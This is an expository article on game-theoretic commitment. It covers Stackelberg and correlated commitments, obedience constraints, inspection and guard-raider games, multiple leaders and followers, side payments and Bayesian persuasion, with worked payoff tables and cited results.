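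### Dropping the leader's obedience constraints

A leader can also commit to a correlated strategy, which is a joint distribution over action profiles. She draws a profile from it, recommends to player 2 his part and plays her own. Because she is committed to playing her part, the distribution has to satisfy only player 2's obedience constraints. In this game, they require that player 1 be at least as likely to be playing U as D when player 2 hears L, and at least as likely to be playing D as U when he hears R.

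The distributions that satisfy both constraints form a polytope with four corners:

| Leader's strategy | Follower's reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| U | L | 1, 1 |
| Half U, half D | L | 0.5, 0.5 |
| D | R | 2, 1 |
| Half U, half D | R | 2.5, 0.5 |

Commitment thus expands the achievable payoffs from the single point (1, 1) to a four-sided region with these corners, and raises the highest total payoff from 2 to 3. In any game, the distributions achievable with commitment include every correlated equilibrium, because commitment only removes constraints.

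Each corner pairs a strategy of the leader with a best reply to it. In general, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) prove in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* that the distributions satisfying the follower's obedience constraints, whether or not they satisfy the leader's, are exactly the averages of such pairs. The profiles in such a distribution can be grouped by the recommendation the follower hears. Among the profiles that recommend R, the leader's actions occur in certain proportions, which form a mixed strategy, and the obedience constraint for R requires R to be a best reply to it. The same is true of every other recommendation, so the whole distribution is an average of these pairs, weighted by how often the follower hears each recommendation.

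### Why commitment is worth at least any correlated equilibrium

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as her Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. The proof can use the same sorting. In any correlated equilibrium, the leader has an expected payoff for each recommendation the follower might hear. Her overall payoff is a weighted average of these, so at least one of them is as high as the average. She can commit to the mixed strategy she plays after that recommendation. The recommended action is a best reply to this strategy, and if the follower chooses it, the leader gets at least her correlated equilibrium payoff.

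In Chicken, for instance, the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff gives each driver 5.25. When player 2 hears "swerve", player 1 swerves with probability 2/3, and player 1's expected payoff is 19/3, or about 6.33. When player 2 hears "go", player 1 swerves and gets 2. Player 2 hears "swerve" with probability 3/4, so player 1's expected payoff overall is 3/4 × 19/3 + 1/4 × 2 = 5.25. If player 1 instead commits to swerving with probability 2/3 and player 2 then swerves, player 1 gets 6.33 on average. She does better still by committing to go, which gives her 7.

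Conitzer and Korzhyk prove the same inequality with linear programming. Their program maximises the leader's expected payoff over joint distributions, subject only to the follower's obedience constraints. Adding the leader's constraints gives the program for her best correlated equilibrium. Extra constraints cannot raise a maximum, so the best correlated commitment is worth at least as much to her as any correlated equilibrium.

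The leader can do as well with an ordinary mixed strategy as with a correlated one. Suppose her distribution sometimes recommends L and sometimes R. She can compare her average payoff after each, drop the worse recommendation and scale up the probabilities of the profiles containing the better one. The follower's constraints for that recommendation still hold, because scaling multiplies every term in them by the same number. In the first game, suppose she plays U and recommends L half the time, and otherwise recommends R and tosses a coin between U and D. She gets 1 after L and an average of 2.5 after R, which is 1.75 overall. If she always recommends R and tosses the coin, she gets an average of 2.5.

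At least one optimal distribution therefore always recommends the same action to the follower. He could work out that action from the leader's probabilities, so a leader with one follower needs no private messages.

For each of the follower's actions, an older method solves a linear program to look for the leader's best mixed strategy among those to which that action is a best reply. It then takes the best of the solutions. Both methods run in polynomial time. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains that the problem generalises finding the strategy that guarantees a player the most in a zero-sum game, which can also be done with a linear program. Redrawing the leadership game as a tree is less useful for computation, because the leader's first move would be a choice among infinitely many mixed strategies.

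The inequality does not hold for coarse correlated equilibria. In the variant of paper-scissors-rock, one such equilibrium gives both players more than any leader can get.

A leader gains nothing by committing in a zero-sum game, because she gets the value of the game either way. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) extends this result to all two-player games in which a player who raises their own payoff by switching strategies never raises the other's, and in which a switch that leaves their own payoff unchanged leaves the other's unchanged too. In other games, such as the traveller's dilemma, commitment can help a great deal. Two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 more and the higher claimant gets 2 less. In the only Nash equilibrium, both claim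 2. A traveller who commits to 100 induces the other to claim 99, and gets 97 instead of 2.

### Ties and the replies a leader can induce

These comparisons assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. When player 1 commits to half U and half D in the first game, player 2 is indifferent between L, which gives her 0.5, and R, which gives her 2.5. If he chose L, she would have no best commitment, because she could always improve on a probability of U below one half by moving it closer to one half. He must therefore choose R after this commitment in any equilibrium of the leadership game, so her only equilibrium payoff is 2.5. Even if he would choose L, she could get as close to 2.5 as she likes by putting slightly less than half on U.

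She can do this because some of her strategies make R his only best reply. A leader cannot induce every action in this way. One exception is an action with a duplicate that always pays the follower the same, since he can always choose the duplicate. Another is a weakly dominated action, as in this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |

For player 2, R is as good as L against D and worse against U. If player 1 commits to D, player 2 is indifferent, and she gets 2 if he plays R and 1 if he plays L. She cannot make him strictly prefer R, because putting any probability on U makes L strictly better for him. Every payoff from 1 to 2 is an equilibrium payoff for her as leader, depending on how he breaks the tie.

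*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the leader's equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which is a single number for generic games, meaning all but a negligible set of payoff tables. The upper end of the interval is at least her highest Nash payoff, and the lower end is at least her lowest Nash payoff. In the last game her Nash payoffs run from 1 to 1.5, so a leader whose follower breaks the tie against her does worse than she would in some Nash equilibria.

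The game follows a pattern that Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) used in *Pure or Unstable* to refute the conjecture that a leader's best equilibrium payoff never falls when the follower cares only whether his payoff reaches a threshold. Suppose that player 2 originally gets 2 from D and R, with everything else as in the table. Player 1 can then commit to playing U and D with equal probability and get 2.5. If player 2 instead cares only about getting at least 1, payoffs of 1 and 2 are equivalent for him, so R is weakly dominated and player 1's best equilibrium payoff drops to 2.

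### The inspection game

Commitment can help a leader even when she does not change her strategy. In this inspection game, an inspector chooses whether to carry out a costly check, and an inspectee chooses whether to obey a rule:

| | Comply | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| **Do not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Inspect** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

If both choose simultaneously, the only Nash equilibrium is mixed. The inspector inspects with probability 1/10, which makes the inspectee indifferent, since the expected payoff from a violation is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. The inspectee violates with probability 1/5, which makes the inspector indifferent. The inspector's expected payoff is −2.

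If the inspector instead commits to the same probability of 1/10, the inspectee is still indifferent, but in equilibrium he complies, and the inspector's payoff rises to −1/10. The inspectee gets 0 in both games. Certain compliance is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the inspector would stop inspecting and the inspectee would then violate. A binding commitment prevents the inspector from stopping. An inspector who does not want to rely on an indifferent inspectee to comply can commit to inspecting with probability 0.11. A violation then gives the inspectee −1 on average, so he strictly prefers to comply, and the inspector gets −0.11.

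*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) credits Michael Maschler with this idea of inspector leadership and applies it to an inspector who has to spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. If the inspector can commit to the mixed equilibrium strategy, the inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain.

The inspection game illustrates a general theorem in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*. If both players use all their actions in a Nash equilibrium of a generic game, every follower action is a best reply to the leader's equilibrium strategy. In the inspection game, that strategy gives the inspector −0.1 against compliance and −9.6 against a violation, and her equilibrium payoff of −2 is the average of the two, with weights 4/5 and 1/5. Unless all the follower's actions give the leader the same payoff, as in matching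 pennies, she can commit to her equilibrium strategy, or one very close to it, and induce an action that gives her more than the average. If she commits to the equilibrium strategy itself, the follower gets the same payoff as in the equilibrium.

A second theorem in that paper is that, in a generic game, if the leader's optimal commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. The follower's reply is strictly best, so it stays the same if the leader adds a small probability of another action. If another action gave her a higher payoff against that reply, she could gain by adding it, and the original commitment would not be optimal. In the first game, for example, committing to D is not optimal because she gains by mixing in some U. So if the optimal commitment in a generic game gives the leader more than every Nash equilibrium, it must be randomised.

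### Unstable commitments

A leader who randomises depends on how the follower breaks ties. Bulinski and colleagues call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best reply to it that gives the leader less. They prove that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn from any continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the optimal commitment is unique and is either a single action or an unstable mixture. If the follower's payoffs are random as well, then with probability 1 an optimal single action is also stable.

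The proof starts from the set of leader strategies to which a given follower action is a best reply. This set is a polytope, and the leader's payoff is linear on it, so her optimum lies at a corner. If she mixes actions at that corner, it lies on the border with the polytope of some other follower action, so the follower is indifferent between the two replies. The commitment is stable only if the leader is indifferent as well, which has probability zero when payoffs are drawn at random. In zero-sum games the leader is always indifferent too, because two replies that are equally good for the follower are equally good for her, but these games are too rare to affect the theorem.

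Together with the result about single actions, this implies that in almost every game where commitment beats all Nash equilibria, the optimal commitment is unstable. The damage from an unfavourable reply is 2 in the first game and 9.5 in the inspection game, where an inspectee who violates at the tie leaves the inspector with −9.6. Bulinski and colleagues also draw the leader's payoffs uniformly between −W and W, and show that the probability of an optimal mixture with damage at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/W, so small damage is rare when the payoffs vary widely.

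The theorem concerns the exact optimum, and a leader can often protect herself by stopping short of it while giving up little of her payoff. Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods such as the robust equilibrium of Gan and colleagues, which assumes that the follower chooses the reply that is worst for the leader among those within some margin of his best. If the margin in the first game is 0.1, player 1 should play U with probability slightly below 0.45, which guarantees her a payoff of almost 2.45.

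Breaking a tie with a small shift in probabilities is harder when the leader cannot adjust them freely. Security agencies have used leadership models to randomise checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and to assign air marshals to flights. A defender with limited guards and restricted schedules may be unable to make the shift, so a plan that relies on ties being broken in her favour can do worse than predicted.

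### What happens to the follower

The theorems guarantee something for the leader and nothing for the follower. Player 2 gets 1 without commitment in the first game and only 0.5 when player 1 commits optimally. In other games he may gain. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* contains an example in which the leader has two optimal commitments:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
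|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Centre** | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3.5, 1 |

If she commits to bottom, he replies with right and the payoffs are 3.5 and 1. If she commits to an even mixture of top and centre, he is indifferent between left and middle, and the payoffs are 3.5 and 2.5 if he chooses left.

Whether he gains or loses also depends on what would have happened without commitment. The simultaneous game has three Nash equilibria, with payoffs of (3.5, 1), (2.5, 2.5) and about (1.46, 0.71). If the players would otherwise have reached the second, committing to bottom lowers his payoff by 1.5. If they would have reached the first, committing to the mixture raises his payoff by 1.5 and leaves hers unchanged.

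If the leader got 3.6 instead of 3.5 from bottom and right, bottom would be her only optimal commitment, and if she got 3.4, the mixture would be. At 3.5 both are optimal, but bottom is safer, because the mixture leaves the follower indifferent and she gets only 1.5 if he answers it with middle. If she doesn't trust him to break the tie in her favour, she may commit to bottom, and he then gets 1 instead of 2.5.

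### Followers who learn by playing

So far the follower has known the leader's probabilities before he chose. If the game is repeated many times, he may instead adapt to what she has done. Learning rules commonly aim for low regret, which means that over the whole history the follower earns almost as much per round as he would have earned by always playing the best single action. Low swap regret is stricter, requiring that he could not have gained much by replacing each action, wherever he used it, with another.

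A leader can exploit a follower whose regret is low but whose swap regret is not. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes an example from Deng and colleagues:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed strategy gets the leader more than 0. To make the follower play right, she has to play up at least half the time, and then she gets at most 0 on average when he plays right. Suppose instead that she plays up in the first half of the rounds and down in the second, against a follower who always chooses the action with the best total so far. He plays left throughout the first half, and its total is high enough by then that he keeps playing it for the first tenth of the second half. After that he switches to right, and middle's total does not catch up until the end. The leader gets 2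 in each round he plays right, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

The follower has no regret, since no single action would have earned him more over the whole history. But whenever he played right, she played down, and middle would have earned him 1 more. The history satisfies his coarse constraint but violates his obedience constraint. A follower with low swap regret would have switched to middle.

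Deng and colleagues proved that no leader can gain in this way against a follower whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. The proof groups the rounds by the follower's action, as the earlier argument grouped the profiles by his recommendation. In each group, his action is nearly a best reply to the leader's average strategy, so she gets at most slightly more than her best commitment payoff. The excess is at most a constant times his swap regret, but the constant depends on the game and can be very large. Suppose the leader gets 1 from one profile and 0 from all others, and the follower's action in that profile always earns him 0.001 less than his best reply. Her best commitment is worth 0, but a follower with a swap regret of 0.001 per round can give her 1 per round.

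Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a learning rule by its menu, the set of long-run distributions of play that an opponent can produce against it. If the learner has no weakly dominated actions, every rule with vanishing swap regret has the same menu, which consists of the distributions that satisfy the learner's obedience constraints. Against such a learner in the first game, player 1 can steer the average payoffs to any point in the four-sided region but to no point outside it.

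Low swap regret is not always in the learner's interest. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point to contract settings where both sides do better if the learner uses a rule that the other can manipulate. Choosing a learning rule is itself a commitment, which makes the learner the leader. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024), the learner commits to a rule and the opponent replies with its most profitable sequence of actions. The learner can find the best rule with low regret in polynomial time, even when it knows only how likely each of the opponent's possible payoffs is.

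## Several followers and several leaders

A leader's best commitment gives her at least as high a payoff as any correlated equilibrium when she has one follower, but this is not guaranteed when she has two or more. The followers still face a game among themselves after she commits, and her payoff depends on how they play it. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions about two players do not hold with three or more.

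### A guard and two raiders

In a team game, one player faces two opponents who have identical payoffs. For example, a guard protects one of two gates, west or east, and each of two raiders goes to one of them. If both raiders go to the unprotected gate, each gets 5 and the guard gets −5. Otherwise everybody gets 0.

Suppose all three choose at the same time and independently, with the raiders going west with probabilities y and z. The guard loses 5yz on average if she protects the east gate and 5(1 − y)(1 − z) if she protects the west gate, and she picks the gate with the smaller loss. The product of the two losses is at most 25/16, because y(1 − y) and z(1 − z) are each at most 1/4. The smaller loss is therefore at most 5/4, so she loses at most 5/4 in any Nash equilibrium. She loses exactly 5/4 if everybody tosses a private coin.

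If the guard commits to tossing a coin and the raiders know this, they can both go west. Each then gets 5/2 on average, and neither gains by going east alone. In the simultaneous game the guard would respond to this by protecting the west gate, but her commitment prevents that. Other mixtures are no safer, since the raiders can both go to the gate she protects less often, and she then loses at least 5/2. She can therefore lose twice as much by committing as she does in the worst Nash equilibrium.

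Whether it does depends on the raiders. If each tosses a private coin instead of coordinating, they are still in equilibrium with each other and the guard loses only 5/4. If she commits to always protecting the west gate, both raiders going west is an equilibrium, because a raider who goes east alone gets nothing. She then loses 0. But both raiders going east is also an equilibrium, and in that one she loses 5.

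Many models assume that the followers choose the equilibrium the leader likes best. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) accepts this for a single follower, who loses nothing by breaking ties in the leader's favour, but not for several followers, who may all prefer a different equilibrium. The raiders, for example, would not choose to meet at the protected gate. The paper therefore has the leader plan for the worst equilibrium that her commitment allows. By this standard, the guard's best commitment is the coin toss, with a loss of 5/2.

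A raider does not gain by leading either. In the simultaneous game, a mediator can toss a coin and privately send both raiders to the same gate, while the guard tosses her own coin. This correlated equilibrium gives each raider 5/2. If one raider instead commits to going west with probability y, her partner knows y but not which gate she has drawn. Against a guard who also knows y, the partner does best by going west with probability 1 − y. Each raider then gets 5y(1 − y), which is at most 5/4, half of her payoff in the correlated equilibrium.

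The team-maxmin payoff is the highest payoff that team members can guarantee by randomising independently. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) cites a 1997 proof by von Stengel and Koller that no Nash equilibrium gives the team more. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) shows that when payoffs are never negative and each of n players, including the adversary, has m actions, a team that could guarantee v with correlation can guarantee at least v/m^(n−2) without it, and that some games attain this bound. For example, if three raiders must all find the one open gate out of three, they succeed with probability 1/3 when they move together and 1/27 when they choose separately, which is a ninth as often.

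### The wildlife refuge

The raider who leads can recover her loss by committing to a correlated strategy. She draws a gate at random, tells only her partner, and goes there herself. Her partner wants to go there too, the guard learns nothing, and each raider gets 5/2 again. A mediator could do the same for the raiders in this game. Conitzer and Korzhyk construct a game in which a leader who sends private recommendations does better than she could with either an ordinary mixed commitment or a mediator.

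The manager of a wildlife refuge chooses between two open places, A and B. A lion chooses between A, B and a hiding place, C. A photographer chooses between A, B and staying at home, D. Their payoffs are as follows:

- The manager gets 2 if she is in the same place as the lion, 1 if the lion is at the other open place, and 0 if he hides.
- The lion gets 1 if he meets nobody and 0 otherwise.
- The photographer gets 2 for being in the same place as the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for an unsuccessful trip.

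The manager's optimal commitment is to toss a coin between A and B, send the lion to the other place, and always tell the photographer to stay at home. The lion meets nobody and gets 1, his highest possible payoff, and the manager also gets 1. The photographer learns nothing from a recommendation that never changes. By going to A or B, the photographer would find the lion half the time and get 1 on average, the same as by staying at home.

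The manager cannot do better. The lion can always get 1 by hiding, so he will not follow recommendations that sometimes lead him to meet somebody. This rules out every outcome that gives her 2. To get 1 every time, she needs the lion always in the open and the photographer always at home. She must also send the lion to each open place exactly half the time, since otherwise the photographer would go to the more likely one.

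In the simultaneous game the manager would break this plan, because going to the lion's place would give her 2. Every correlated equilibrium gives her 0, and in none of them does the lion ever meet anybody. If he were ever in the open while she was at A, he would therefore be at B, and she would gain by going there instead. Her obedience constraints hold only if the lion always hides.

An ordinary mixed commitment gives her at most 1/2. If she puts positive probability on both A and B, the lion hides because he might meet her at either place. If she commits to A, the lion can safely go to B only if the photographer never does, and the photographer stays away only if the lion is at B no more than half the time. At best for her, the lion divides his time equally between B and C.

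The manager's messages work only if they tell the lion, but not the photographer, which place she will avoid. If she announced the result of the coin toss publicly, the photographer would go to the lion's place and the lion would hide. A leader with a single follower never needs such secrecy.

However, the plan works only if the lion goes into the open when he is indifferent. That move is weakly dominated, so no commitment can make him strictly prefer it, and a cautious lion might stay at C.

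### One linear program

The linear program for one follower extends to any game with a finite payoff table. Let p(s) be the probability of action profile s, and let player 1 be the leader. The program maximises

Σ p(s) × u₁(s)

over all distributions p that satisfy the obedience constraints of players 2 to n. The refuge game has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 profiles and 12 obedience constraints, six for the lion and six for the photographer. Computers can solve the program in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, although the table itself grows exponentially with the number of players.

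The problem becomes NP-hard if the followers randomise independently and play whichever Nash equilibrium is best for the leader, even with two followers and a leader who has only one action. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) proves this with a game built from a network of two groups of nodes, with links only between the groups. Each follower picks a node from one group, and the followers benefit from picking linked nodes. A follower who picks any node with probability above 1/k becomes exploitable by the other. The leader can get a high payoff only if there are k nodes in each group such that all k × k pairs are linked, and finding such nodes is a known NP-hard problem. The difficulty comes from the followers' independence, because every combination of the nodes they use can occur, whereas a mediator could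 draw only linked pairs.

*Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018) reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader a payoff within a factor of the optimum that is polynomial in the size of the game. This holds whether the followers pick the equilibrium that is best for her or the one that is worst. If the followers use only pure strategies and pick her worst equilibrium, the problem is NP-hard with two followers and just as hard to approximate with three or more.

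*Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (2017) found exact solutions for three-player games with up to 9 actions per player. With 40 actions each, its methods found solutions within 35% of the optimum. For a game of that size, a linear program with 64,000 variables and 3,120 obedience constraints solves the correlated commitment problem exactly.

Conitzer and Korzhyk also measured how often the optimal commitment uses correlation between the recommendations. They generated 50 games of each of several types, with ten actions per player. In games with random payoffs, the recommendations were independent in 8 of the three-player games and 1 of the four-player games. In games where everybody's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, the recommendations were always independent. The figures may overstate the need for correlation in games with many ties,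 because a solver can return a correlated optimum when an independent one is equally good.

### Leaders who can leave the agreement

When several players can commit jointly, the program drops all their obedience constraints, and its objective can be the sum of their payoffs. If both drivers in Chicken are leaders, no obedience constraints remain. They commit to swerving every time and get 6 each, for a total of 12, compared with 10.5 in the best correlated equilibrium. But this version of the program assumes that every leader is willing to join.

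*Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2019) lets leaders choose whether to become followers. Before the game, a mediator publishes a distribution over action profiles for every possible sequence of departures. The leaders then take turns publicly choosing to stay in the agreement or leave it. After each departure a new round begins, and the stage ends when all the remaining leaders choose to stay. The mediator then draws a profile from the matching distribution. Leaders who stayed must play their parts, while those who left become followers and follow their recommendations only if doing so is in their interest.

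An agreement is stable if no leader gains by being the only one to leave. In Chicken, the mediator can announce that if one driver leaves the agreement, the other will go, so the driver who left will swerve and get 2. Both drivers prefer to stay and get 6.

Such threats are not always believable. An example that Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti give in *Computing Correlated Strategies to Commit to with Multiple Leaders* has two leaders and no followers:

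| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **B** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **C** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **E** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An agreement on A and left gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and player 2 nothing. The agreement is stable if the mediator announces that player 1 will play E if player 2 leaves, because player 2 then gets 0 either way. But E also gives player 1 nothing, so once player 2 had left, player 1 would want to leave too, since playing A guarantees her at least 1.

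Castiglioni and colleagues call an agreement perfectly stable if no leader wants to leave after any sequence of departures. The mediator can therefore punish player 2 for leaving only with a distribution that player 1 would stay for. The harshest such distribution has player 1 play C and E with equal probability while player 2 plays left, which gives her 1 and him 1/2. The full agreement must then give player 2 at least 1/2, which leaves at most 4.5 for player 1.

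A further condition, perfect efficiency, requires that the leaders who remain after any departure never pass up an arrangement that would be better for one of them and no worse for the others. If player 2 leaves, player 1 must then choose what is best for herself, which is to commit to C and have player 2 play left. This gives him 1, so the full agreement must give him at least 1 and can give her at most 4. Player 2 does better when threats have to be more credible.

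Stable and perfectly stable agreements exist in every game, because the mediator can use the same correlated equilibrium whatever happens, so leaving changes nothing. Perfectly efficient agreements may not exist. In an example with three leaders, players 1 and 2 would each get 2 by being the only one to leave, but no action profile gives the two of them more than 3 in total, so at least one of them will reject any agreement among all three. Smaller groups might still agree, but which ones do depends on the rules of the agreement stage.

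These conditions also differ in how hard they are to compute with. For games given as payoff tables, a few linear programs are enough to find the stable agreement with the highest total payoff for the leaders. One program per leader finds the worst distribution that the mediator can impose on that leader for leaving alone. Another maximises the leaders' total payoff while giving each leader at least what they would get by leaving. A last one finds a correlated equilibrium for all other sequences of departures.

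Finding some perfectly stable agreement is similarly easy, but finding the best one is not. Even checking that a proposed agreement is perfectly stable takes more than polynomial time, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Castiglioni and colleagues reduce the work by proving that it only matters which leaders have left and who left last, not the full order. With five leaders, this cuts the number of distributions to consider from 326 to 81.

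### A follower who sees the leaders' actions

The leaders discussed so far commit to a joint plan. In many markets and security problems, leaders act separately and are leaders only because someone else moves after them. *Learning Correlated Stackelberg Equilibrium in General-Sum Multi-Leader-Single-Follower Games* (Yu, Xu and Chen, 2022) studies several leaders who choose simultaneously and one follower who sees the actions they actually took before responding. One example is a set of conservation groups that patrol the same area against poachers but care about different species.

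A correlated Stackelberg equilibrium is a distribution over the leaders' actions in which no leader gains by replacing any of her actions with another, given that the follower will reply to the changed combination. The payoffs in each leader's obedience constraints therefore already include the follower's reply. Yu and colleagues assume that this reply is always unique. If the follower were indifferent between replies and each leader expected him to choose the one she prefers, the leaders could expect different replies to the same actions.

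They offer the concept as an alternative to the Nash version that Gan and colleagues proposed in 2018 for security games with several defenders. In those games an exact equilibrium may not exist, and with malicious defenders even an approximate one may not. The new concept avoids this problem mainly because the leaders face an ordinary finite game once the follower's unique replies are known, rather than because of correlation. Such a game has a Nash equilibrium as well as a correlated one. Because the follower sees actions and not mixtures, a leader also loses the advantage of hiding her draw from him.

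Correlation makes the equilibrium easier to learn. If every leader knows her own payoffs and the follower's, and sees the others' mixed strategies, standard learning rules bring the average of their play to within a constant times √(n ln n / T) of equilibrium after T rounds, where n is the number of actions per leader. Quadrupling the rounds therefore halves the distance. If the players see only noisy payoffs from the actions they take, the follower has to try replies to every combination of the leaders' actions. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of leaders, reaching 1,000 for three leaders with ten actions each, and Yu and colleagues regard this growth as unavoidable.

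### Commitments that include payments

A leader may also promise to pay a follower for a particular action, as employers and governments do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which she needs both the payment and the commitment to a mixed strategy:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| **Down** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Down strictly dominates up, so without commitment the players play down and middle, with payoffs of 0 and 2. The leader wants the follower to play left. If she commits to down, she has to pay him 2 to play left, which uses up her whole gain. If she pays nothing, he plays left only if she commits to always playing up, which gives her −1.

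Suppose she plays up with probability 1/3 and pays him 1 whenever the outcome is down and left. The follower then expects 2/3 from each of his three actions, and if he plays left, she gets 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × (2 − 1) = 1/3. Playing up lowers her payoff before payments, but it also makes middle less attractive to him, so she can pay him less to play left. Until the probability of up reaches 1/3, each increase of 0.01 lowers her payoff before payments by 0.03 and her expected payments by 0.04. After that, right becomes the follower's best alternative, and the saving falls to 0.01. The total payoff drops from 2 to 1 because the leader maximises only her own payoff.

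With several followers who play a Nash equilibrium, finding the best commitment with payments is NP-hard, as it is without them. If the leader also sends private recommendations, a single linear program suffices for any number of players. The program has a variable tᵢ(a) for each follower i and action a, equal to the payment for obeying the recommendation a multiplied by the probability of recommending it. The obedience constraint becomes

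Σ p(a, s) × [uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(b, s)] + tᵢ(a) ≥ 0,

and the program subtracts all the tᵢ(a) from the leader's expected payoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that she cannot gain by making payments depend on anything more than whether each follower obeyed.

In the refuge, payments cannot raise the manager's payoff above 1, because she and the lion together get at most 2 and he can always secure 1 by hiding. But she could offer the lion a small reward for coming into the open, so that he strictly prefers to obey, and offer the photographer another for staying at home. The plan would then no longer depend on indifference, at almost no cost to her.

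Followers may also be able to make commitments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider three players who commit in turn to single actions and payments. The first can deter the second from disobeying by promising the third a huge sum to respond to disobedience with whatever action hurts the second most. She never has to pay, because the second player obeys. Finding the optimal commitments takes polynomial time in this case, but it is NP-hard if the players can commit to mixed strategies.

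Payments can also replace a leader. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), each player can pay others for not deviating, up to the most the payer could lose if they deviated. In Chicken, a driver gains 1 by going when the other swerves, and the other loses 4. If each driver promises the other 2 for swerving, a driver who goes when the other swerves gets 7 − 2 = 5. If both swerve, the payments cancel and each keeps 6. The drivers reach a total of 12 without a mediator or a binding commitment to swerve, but somebody has to enforce the payments.

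The drivers would also first have to agree on these promises. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) describes a procedure in which players commit to payments over several rounds, until the outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium. After every round, there is a Nash equilibrium that gives each player less than the planned outcome. If a player departs from the plan, the others stop making commitments and play that equilibrium. A cap on the payments in each round keeps the defector from escaping it by promising larger payments.

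## Players with private information

In the games so far, every player knew what each outcome was worth to everybody. But a judge may not know whether the defendant is guilty, and a firm may not know how strong demand will be. A mediator can coordinate such players too, and the achievable outcomes depend on what the players and the mediator each know.

### Bayes correlated equilibrium

*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) divides a game with uncertain payoffs into two parts. The basic game consists of the players, their actions, the possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state, and payoffs that depend on the state and on all players' actions. The information structure gives each player a private signal and specifies how likely each combination of signals is in each state. The signals may be correlated, so a player's signal can reveal something about what the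 others know.

Suppose a mediator knows the state θ and the players' signals t. Let P(t, θ) be their joint probability, and let σ(a, s | t, θ) be the probability that the mediator then recommends action a to player i and the combination s to the others. The rule σ is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every signal that player i might have, and every pair of actions a and b,

Σ P(t, θ) × σ(a, s | t, θ) × [uᵢ(a, s, θ) − uᵢ(b, s, θ)] ≥ 0,

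where the sum runs over the others' actions, the others' signals and the states. Player i knows two things when choosing, the signal and the recommendation, and obeying must be optimal given both. With only one state and no signals, the inequality is the ordinary obedience constraint. It is still linear in the probabilities the mediator chooses, so linear programming still works.

### The prosecutor and the judge

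In the best-known example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the only player who acts is a judge, who must convict or acquit a defendant. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge gets 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so without further information he acquits. A prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. She decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires her to report the full result.

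Any investigation amounts to a rule for recommending verdicts. Let g be the probability that the prosecutor recommends conviction if the defendant is guilty, and h the probability if he is innocent. The judge follows a recommendation to convict only if 0.7h ≤ 0.3g, so the total probability of conviction, 0.3g + 0.7h, is at most 0.6g ≤ 0.6. The prosecutor reaches 0.6 by always recommending conviction if the defendant is guilty, and doing so 3/7 of the time if he is innocent.

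A judge who hears "convict" then believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3/0.6 = 1/2. He is indifferent between the verdicts, and the example assumes he convicts. A judge who hears "acquit" knows the defendant is innocent. Overall, the judge convicts 60% of defendants, although he knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. His verdict is right with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the same as if he acquitted everybody, so he gains nothing from the investigation. To avoid relying on an indifferent judge, the prosecutor can lower the probability that he hears "convict" when the defendant is innocent from 3/7 to 0.42. He then strictly prefers to convict when he hears "convict", and convicts 59.4% of defendants.

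The prosecutor is a leader who commits to what she will reveal instead of to an action. If she could report whatever she liked, she would announce guilt after every result, and the judge would ignore her reports.

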